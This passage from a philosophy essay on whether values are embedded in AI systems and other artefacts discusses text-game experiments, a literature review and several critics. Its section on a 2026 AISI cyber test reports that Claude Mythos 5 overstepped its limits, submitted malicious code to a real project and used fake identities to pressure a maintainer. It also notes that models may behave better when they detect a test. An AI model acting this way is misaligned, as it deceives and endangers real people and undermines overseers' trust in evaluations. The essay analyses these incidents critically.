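The paper gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it is hard to tell how much either method helped. If the conscience had no effect and each category was equally likely to go up or down, at least 10 of 13 would improve about 5% of the time (378 out of 8,192 possible patterns), and at least 12 of 13 about 0.2% of the time. This rough check overstates the evidence because the categories overlap. For example, an agent that kills less also does less physical harm. Still, the results make it likely that both methods reduced wrongdoing in general.

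The results are much less encouraging for honesty, one of the values that Swoboda and Lauwaert say AI can embody. Deception increased with both methods, even though the prompt told GPT-4 not to lie. One proposed explanation is that the conscience's training examples may not have clearly marked white lies and lies of omission as wrong, whereas the games counted both as deception. That would be a failure of specification, like the rules that gave hens floor space but no nests. It doesn't explain GPT-4's increase, which was marginal.

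The honesty result shows how representing a value differs from embedding it. GPT-4 had the instruction not to lie throughout the game, so the value was represented. It was also designed, since Pan and colleagues added the instruction to promote honesty. But the model did not become more honest, so by van de Poel's conditions the prompt did not embed honesty. A representation can help to embed a value, as it probably did with killing and stealing, but only if it affects what the agent does when other goals conflict with that value. The version that ignored achievements suggests that conflicting goals were part of the problem.

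It is also debatable whether a prompt is part of the design. A prompt that a company permanently includes in a product is part of the system, but one that a player types in before a game looks more like an instruction for use, and the next player can leave it out.

### How researchers have applied the three notions

Research on trustworthy AI often stops before testing whether a system serves a value. Mehrotra and colleagues searched the 2018–2025 proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, for papers that mention trustworthiness. They found 241, excluded 6 extended abstracts, and kept 43 of the remaining 235 because they contributed to understanding the subject. They then looked for designed, embedded and realized values in each.

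Three researchers first coded a quarter of the papers independently and compared their results using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their first result was 0.62, which corresponds to agreeing on 81% of the codes if chance alone would give 50% agreement. After about two months of discussing and recoding, they reached 0.91, or about 95% on the same assumption. The final figure shows that the three came to read the papers in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that other researchers would too.

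Transparency was the most common designed value, appearing in 26 papers, followed by fairness in 19 and accountability in 12. Privacy appeared in 8, while security and human oversight appeared in 5 each. Mehrotra and colleagues think this list leans too far towards technical qualities and neglects values such as social justice and environmental sustainability. They report a "significant gap" between the designed, embedded and realized values of AI systems. For example, explanations are meant to help people judge an AI system, but may instead lead them to trust it without good reason.

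The review gives examples of such gaps but doesn't count them. It could hardly have done so, because it studied papers about AI rather than the systems themselves, and 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly verify or validate their claims. Five of the other nine relied on surveys, which can measure whether people trust a system but not whether it deserves that trust. So the review is good evidence of which values researchers talk about, but weaker evidence of how often AI systems fail to serve them.

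Mehrotra and colleagues also change what they mean by "embodied value". The introduction uses van de Poel's meaning, but the method section drops the test of proper use. In the results, they say that the embodied value of explainable AI depends on how well it fulfils its purpose without compromising other aims, such as accuracy and privacy. This is stricter than van de Poel's account, under which a dike can embody safety even if it ruins the view.

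The coding relied on pairs of designed and realized values. Comparing the two can show that something went wrong, but without the embedded value, it can't show whether the fault lies in the design or in how people use the system.

### Claude Mythos 5 and honesty

A recent incident shows how hard it can be to separate faults of design from faults of use in an AI agent. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. The constitution is used in training and makes honesty one of the models' designed values. In July, one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, deceived real people during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

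Anthropic wrote the constitution for models on general release, and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, so the constitution alone doesn't settle what Anthropic designed the model for. But Anthropic described the conduct as a failure of the model's alignment, which suggests that it wanted the model to be honest.

The agents in AISI's *Incident Report* had to solve a security exercise, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

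According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of 44. Not all of these actions were dishonest, and the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Even so, nine runs are more evidence than the single accident that van de Poel thought was not enough to call a self-driving car unsafe.

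#### Whether the test was proper use

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity). It says these conditions do not reflect how companies offer such models to the public, and that its own choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve without going beyond its limits. One could therefore argue that this was improper use and that the results are not evidence about embedded value.

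That is a reasonable defence for the runs with faulty instructions, but AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. The missing filters are a weaker excuse. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 comes without the classifiers that Anthropic builds into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Invited customers use Mythos 5 for defensive security work, so a security exercise without those filters is close to its ordinary use.

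The answer also depends on whether one is judging the model or the whole system, since filters are a separate part of the system. Testing without filters is a poor way to judge the whole system, but it can show a good deal about the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test in which the filters were switched off to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. A product might embody safety because its filters stop attacks, even if the model inside it does not embody safety. Filters can't make the model honest in the same way, because the model has still lied even if someone intercepts the lie.

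No one told the agents to deceive people, or told them not to. AISI says it wasn't clear beforehand that models with alignment training needed such a prohibition. Anthropic could in theory define proper use so that operators must list everything an agent may not do. That would resemble the self-driving car whose owner had to take over within half a second. It would also make honesty depend on the operator's instructions rather than on the model, but the point of embedding a value is that users can rely on it without spelling it out.

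#### What the model could say about its own conduct

Dishonesty normally involves an intention to deceive, and van de Poel denies that artificial agents have intentions. He can still say that an agent fails to serve honesty if it regularly gives people false beliefs. But the information that guided the agent matters. An actor who lies on stage is not dishonest, and an agent in a simulated network may have good reason to treat the people it meets as part of the exercise.

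Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

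This goes further than the text games, in which GPT-4 failed to follow an instruction it was given. Mythos 5 could correctly apply a moral consideration to its own situation and still act against it. An agent's answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the same consideration was active while it was working on its task. But if the consideration becomes active only when someone asks, the value doesn't guide the agent's work as designers need it to.

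#### Designed, embedded and realized value in the test

Honesty was probably a designed value of Mythos 5, but in several runs it was clearly not realized. Safety was realized in the sense that AISI found no harm to the people the agent targeted, but this was due to the maintainer and the practice of reviewing code before accepting it. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

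The test gives good reason to doubt that Anthropic had embedded honesty in Mythos 5 for long, difficult tasks that the model carries out alone. It doesn't show that the model is dishonest in ordinary conversation, and most of the test runs went as AISI intended. Van de Poel's definition covers whether an agent embodies honesty, but not in how many settings or how reliably. A single yes or no is not very informative for a model that people use for everything from recipes to security work.

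AISI (2026) describes the incident as partly a failure of alignment, by which it means whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including within the limits people set. This definition is close to that of a successfully embedded value, and it includes the reliability that van de Poel's definition lacks. However, it refers to intentions rather than values, so a model that reliably deceives people because its developers want it to would be aligned in this sense.

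"Disembodying" is probably the wrong word for what happened. A language model normally keeps the same trained parameters throughout a task, so Mythos 5 did not unlearn honesty during the test. More likely, training had never made it honest enough for such tasks. AISI says deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the goal. But the accounts and instructions that one agent left for others show that a group of agents can change its behaviour even if no single model does. Storing old versions of the model would not reverse such a change, because the change is in the agents' surroundings.

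The incident also shows why van de Poel wants people to monitor AI systems and be able to intervene. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. AISI is now adding one and tightening limits on internet access.

Simulations are a safer way to check a model before release. In September 2026, AISI used one to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The test put no real person at risk, and the results were available before the public could use the model, as van de Poel wanted from a test of embedded value.

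Unlike a dike, a language model may behave differently if it detects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. If the reason is better training, Anthropic has come closer to embedding honesty, but if it is awareness, the good behaviour may not carry over to proper use. Evaluators may also be too quick to dismiss bad behaviour if the model says that it took the situation for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise them to count such behaviour as important evidence anyway.

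## 2022–2026: critics who locate values in people and practices

Anyone who asks whether Anthropic embedded honesty in Mythos 5 assumes that a model can have that value. Deborah Johnson, who had argued in 2006 that designers build intentions into computers, rejected this assumption in 2023 with the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio. They argued that values stay in human beings, and that the word "embedding" wrongly treats values as fixed things that engineers can put into an object.

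Johnson and Verdicchio take from psychology the definition of a value as whatever a person or group regards as important. Social values are abstract, so people have to interpret them, and the interpretations change. They say, for example, that respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' consent before experimenting on them.

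Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish two meanings of "AI". It can mean computational artefacts, such as algorithms, programs and robots, and they think a string of ones and zeros is the wrong sort of thing to contain a social idea. It can also mean a sociotechnical system, which does include values because it includes people, but they think "embedding" still suggests something too fixed.

### Three cases

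The first case is a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) of how a social network distributed an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisement was deliberately gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Whenever a user loaded a page, an algorithm ran an auction among advertisers and chose the winner mainly by bid and partly by how likely the user was to click. Companies selling consumer products compete for young women's attention, so reaching them costs more. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias came from the code together with the auction, the advertisers' budgets and social ideas about gender and shopping, and was not in the code itself.

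Van de Poel could accept all of this. Under his system-level definitions, an auction's rules are part of the system, so the network could change who sees job advertisements by changing either the code or the rule that the highest bidder usually wins. Johnson and Verdicchio read him too narrowly, as thinking that designers put values into AI by rewriting its code.

Their second case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn how people talk. Trolls coordinated to teach it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was publishing racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that Tay was racist, but only if "Tay" includes the people it learned from. They add that changing the code alone could not have prevented such tweets. Programmers would also have needed to know a society's current attitudes, control who talked to Tay and censor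 some of what it wrote.

But the trolls also changed the software. Suppose Microsoft had copied Tay just before the shutdown and let the copy talk only to polite users. It would probably have insulted some of them, at least until it learned from them not to, whereas a copy from before the launch probably would not have. The users are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the program. Van de Poel would not say that Tay embodied racism, since nobody designed it for that, but he can say that the later copy was more likely than the earlier one to produce racist tweets in ordinary use.

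The third case is the Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, which detects incoming rockets, works out whether they threaten a valuable target and intercepts those that do. Its designers wanted it to protect Israeli lives. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine that it stops every rocket until Hamas finds a tactic that defeats it, such as launching many rockets at once or firing them from too close to intercept. They ask whether the value is then "disembedded", whether Hamas disembedded it, and whether the system now embodies the opposite value.

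Van de Poel and Kroes can easily answer the last question. Nobody designed the Iron Dome to harm Israelis, and failing to stop a rocket is different from firing one. The system also keeps its embedded value if a rocket gets through, just as a sound dike keeps its potential to protect people even if an extraordinary storm floods the land behind it.

The case is harder to judge if the new tactic becomes normal. Suppose the sea rises until the yearly chance of exceeding a certain water level goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The dike is unchanged but protects people less well. Van de Poel and Kroes could say that it still serves safety in the circumstances its engineers planned for. If they judged it by present circumstances instead, an embedded value could fade without any change to the artefact. Their phrase "appropriate circumstances" allows both answers.

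### The metaphor and the disagreement

Much of this dispute is about what it means for a value to be "in" an artefact. Van de Poel and Kroes defended extrinsic final value because they had already accepted that an artefact has no final value apart from its relations to other things, so they don't treat safety as an intrinsic value of a dike.

An embedded value is like fragility. A glass in a cupboard is fragile, although nobody can extract its fragility or see it at work before the glass breaks. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that code alone cannot stand for bias, because people can observe bias only when a program runs and someone interprets the results. Their argument is a good reason to test programs in realistic settings, but it doesn't show that two programs are equally fair before anyone runs them.

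They also suspect writers on value sensitive design of concluding too quickly that a product has certain values because its designers considered them. Some do, but van de Poel and Kroes avoid this by also requiring the artefact to be conducive to the value.

Even without the metaphor, Johnson and Verdicchio disagree with van de Poel about what a value is. They think a technology's values are those that people attribute to it, so the Iron Dome can stand for protection to Israelis and for domination to their opponents. Van de Poel ties value to the reasons people have, whether or not they recognize them. He can therefore say that patients who trust the badly designed pacemaker are mistaken to attribute safety to it. This is harder for Johnson and Verdicchio to say, although they accept that people have reasons for attributing values and that an artefact's characteristics are among those reasons.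 To explain when such reasons are good, they would need to consider what the pacemaker does to patients, which would bring them close to van de Poel's test.

These critics propose co-production as an alternative to embedding. In this framework, associated with Sheila Jasanoff, technology and society shape each other. For example, racism in society shaped the chatbot Tay, and Tay gave people a new example of what racism could be. Co-production helps explain how a technology and the values around it develop over the years, but it is less useful for choosing between two chatbots because it doesn't indicate which would treat people better.

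### How technology changes values

Van de Poel agrees that values change. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, explain how technology can bring this about, using the work of the American pragmatist John Dewey. They regard values as tools for evaluating situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others. The process has four steps:

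1. A new technology creates what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what.
2. Their immediate reaction conflicts with a value they already hold in general form.
3. The conflict leads them to inquire into the situation, trying out new interpretations of the value and new ways of acting.
4. The result may stay local or spread to other situations.

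Van de Poel and Kudina call it *value dynamism* when people reinterpret a value only for the case at hand, *value adaptation* when the new interpretation spreads, and *value emergence* when no existing value helps and people develop a new one.

Their main example of value dynamism is Google Glass, the glasses with a camera and internet connection that Google introduced in 2013. Google understood privacy as control over information and promised it to the wearer, but that did little for everyone else. People could not tell whether a wearer was filming them on a date, in a cinema or in a gym locker room, and some spoke of "the end of privacy as we know it". As people worked out what bothered them, they developed ideas of privacy that also covered shared spaces and relationships.

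The other two examples fit their types less clearly. Van de Poel and Kudina present the European "right to be forgotten" of 2014 as value adaptation, because people who had welcomed the internet's permanent memory found that a teacher could lose a job over an old photograph. But they admit that it might fit any of the three types, since a British law of 1974 already allowed some criminal convictions to be disregarded after a time. Sustainability is their case of value emergence, although a German writer on forestry had coined the term by 1713. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (Van de Poel, 2022), a summary for a wider audience, adds the example of explainability, which people began to demand because they could not see how machine learning systems reach their results.

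The mechanism is plausible for Google Glass, but it leaves open whether privacy itself changed or only people's understanding of it. People in locker rooms surely had reason to object to hidden cameras before 2013. *Understanding value change* (2022) separates descriptive accounts of what people come to value from normative ones, and asks whether moral values themselves can change. A pragmatist can answer that a value is a tool, and that people change it when it no longer helps with their problems. Someone who thinks values exist independently of people's beliefs will say that Google Glass helped people discover what privacy already required.

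Dewey also rejected the usual contrast between instrumental and final value, which the 2014 chapter's argument about dikes depends on. He thought that every end is provisional and also a means to something further. Van de Poel and Kudina say they don't aim to agree with him on everything, and they set this part of his work aside.

### Designing for values that change

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, had objected that an embedded value cannot change if it depends on the designers' original intentions. Value change raises a different problem, because here the artefact may stay the same while the value changes. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, a paper that van de Poel co-wrote, distinguish five kinds of change. On van de Poel's account of embedded value, they affect an existing design differently:

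| What changes | Example | Consequence for the existing design |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in energy technology | It doesn't embody the value unless someone redesigns it |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, once studies link wind turbine noise to neighbours' complaints | It may harm a value that nobody designed it for |
| The priority of values | Car makers give more weight to people outside the car | Its embedded values stay the same, but people may judge it differently |
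| The meaning of a value | Privacy as control of data, as well as a room of one's own | It may embody the value in one sense only |
| The specification of a value | The European Union outlaws battery cages for hens | It may no longer meet the requirements |

So the account is compatible with value change if anyone who claims that a value is embedded also says which understanding of it they mean. Google may have embedded privacy in Glass in the sense of control over the wearer's data, but not in the sense that mattered to bystanders. The design fixes what the glasses can do and what their makers were aiming at, but not how much people should care about either.

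The first row implies, oddly, that an old windmill can contribute to sustainability without embodying it. The mill runs without fuel, but if sustainability emerged as a value only in the twentieth century, its builders could not have designed the mill for it. A group could embed the value later by restoring the mill to produce clean power and teaching others to run it for that purpose, because van de Poel counts a new use plan as redesign.

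Van der Weij and colleagues suggest three ways to prepare for value change. One is to anticipate it, for instance by describing present moral views and imagining what controversies a technology might cause and how people might settle them. Another is to start with small experiments and keep monitoring and redesigning the technology throughout its life. A tool called ValueMonitor searches texts for values that the writers do not name. *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) proposes a diagram for tracking changes in values and other parts of a project from the first design to maintenance.

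Monitoring shows what people value, but Van der Weij and colleagues say that designers should care about values that are backed by moral reasons. If a company learned from a survey that its customers had grown used to hidden cameras, it would not yet have a reason to remove the recording light from its glasses.

The third way is to choose a design that can cope with change. Designers can make a product adaptable, like software with settings that users can alter, or flexible in use, like a thermostat that people can adjust by hand. They can also aim for *value robustness*, which means the design remains good enough even if people later interpret or rank the values differently.

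Van der Weij and colleagues recommend choosing the design with the best average score across several possible sets of values. But that design may not be good enough under every set. Suppose designers score two imaginary pairs of smart glasses out of ten on three understandings of privacy. The first pair scores 10, 9 and 2, for an average of 7, and the second scores 6 on all three. If the lowest acceptable score is 5, the first pair fails badly if the third understanding prevails. For a value like privacy or safety, the second pair may be the better choice despite its lower average.

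A design that is easy to adapt to new values may also do less to secure the present ones. A householder can use the manual thermostat to save energy or to heat an empty house. A speed bump works partly because a driver in a hurry can't lower it.

### Whether design gets too much credit

Steinert (2024), in *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance*, criticizes philosophers for focusing on design and neglecting what happens to a technology afterwards. He calls this habit the "design paradigm", a phrase he takes from Mark Young. He finds it in van de Poel and Kroes, and in Miller, who stressed how long values in artefacts last but said little about the work that makes them last.

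According to Steinert, maintenance can preserve a value or change it. Repairing a road preserves safety. Changing the part of an algorithm that produces biased results, or reducing a social media platform's notifications, can bring a technology closer to a value its first designers neglected. Traffic safety also depends on rules and habits, which people maintain through fines and driving lessons.

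He also adds two stages to design and use. The first comes before design, when engineering courses and employers influence which values designers aim for. Engineers whose degrees mainly taught them to save money and improve efficiency will tend to design for those values. The second is disposal after use, which a product's use plan may not cover. A laptop may serve its owner perfectly and still end up in a landfill in a poorer country.

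Disposal is a gap in the account, because a test of proper use could easily stop when the owner switches a laptop off for the last time. Maintenance fits better, since a neglected dike can lose its embedded safety, and engineers who strengthen it for a new purpose are redesigning it. But if repairing, updating, writing rules and teaching new uses all count as design, the claim that embedded values come from design loses much of its content.

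Other critics object to how value sensitive design divides up the work. In *From design intentions to critical practice*, Pozzi and Tacq (2024) describe it as running "top-down", from ethical aims chosen at the start to technical specifications. In their edited collection *Design Philosophy after the Technology Turn*, Secomandi and Verbeek (2026) want philosophers to stop keeping their distance from design practice and to consider "a designerly way of doing philosophy".

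In a chapter of *Moments of Reading*, Viader Guerrero, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) criticize an arrangement in which philosophers define ideals such as democracy and designers then build them into AI. In two workshops in 2023, they gave groups triangular cards with concepts related to AI, democracy and design, and asked them to connect the cards. Some groups broke the suggested rules by merging two cards or adding a second approach to design. Viader Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the relations between these concepts are not given in advance.

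The workshops illustrate how people can work out the meaning of a value together, but they don't test whether a finished system can serve that value. Steinert thinks the debate gives design too much credit, whereas the workshop paper argues that designers should do more than carry out other people's definitions. Van de Poel could accept that larger role, since he holds that turning a value into requirements takes judgement.

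Another chapter in the collection, *Toward a Design Philosophy That Studies the Design of Artifacts* (2026), argues that value sensitive design cannot extend beyond artefacts to the world around them. It discusses digital twins, which are computer models that mirror real things. Blok, in *Philosophy of Technology in the Digital Age*, gives the example of DestinE, a digital twin of the Earth. He argues that an "accurate" copy of the planet presupposes that people understand the world as data. Designers could check such a model for accuracy and openness without asking whether it is good to see the Earth as data. Van de Poel's system-level definitions cover the model's users and rules, but they also leave that question out.

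A defender of the account can concede to these critics that people other than designers shape values, that values change, and that years of maintenance may matter more than the original plan. Some designs still serve a value better than others. A town choosing between two speed bumps may have inherited its idea of safety, and it will have to maintain whichever bump it builds, but it still needs to know before it opens the street if drivers can hardly feel one of them.

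Johnson and Verdicchio need such comparisons too, because they want AI systems that support important social values and recommend changing social arrangements as well as code. To find out whether a different auction rule would be fairer to women looking for jobs, the social network would have to work out who would see the advertisements if everyone followed the new rule. Van de Poel uses the same method to test whether a system is conducive to a value.

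This reply supports the condition of being conducive to a value better than the condition about designers' intentions. The auction steered the job advertisement away from women, although nobody intended this. Johnson and Verdicchio can call the whole system biased, but van de Poel's 2020 version cannot count that bias as an embedded disvalue, just as it could not count the recommender system's echo chambers as one.
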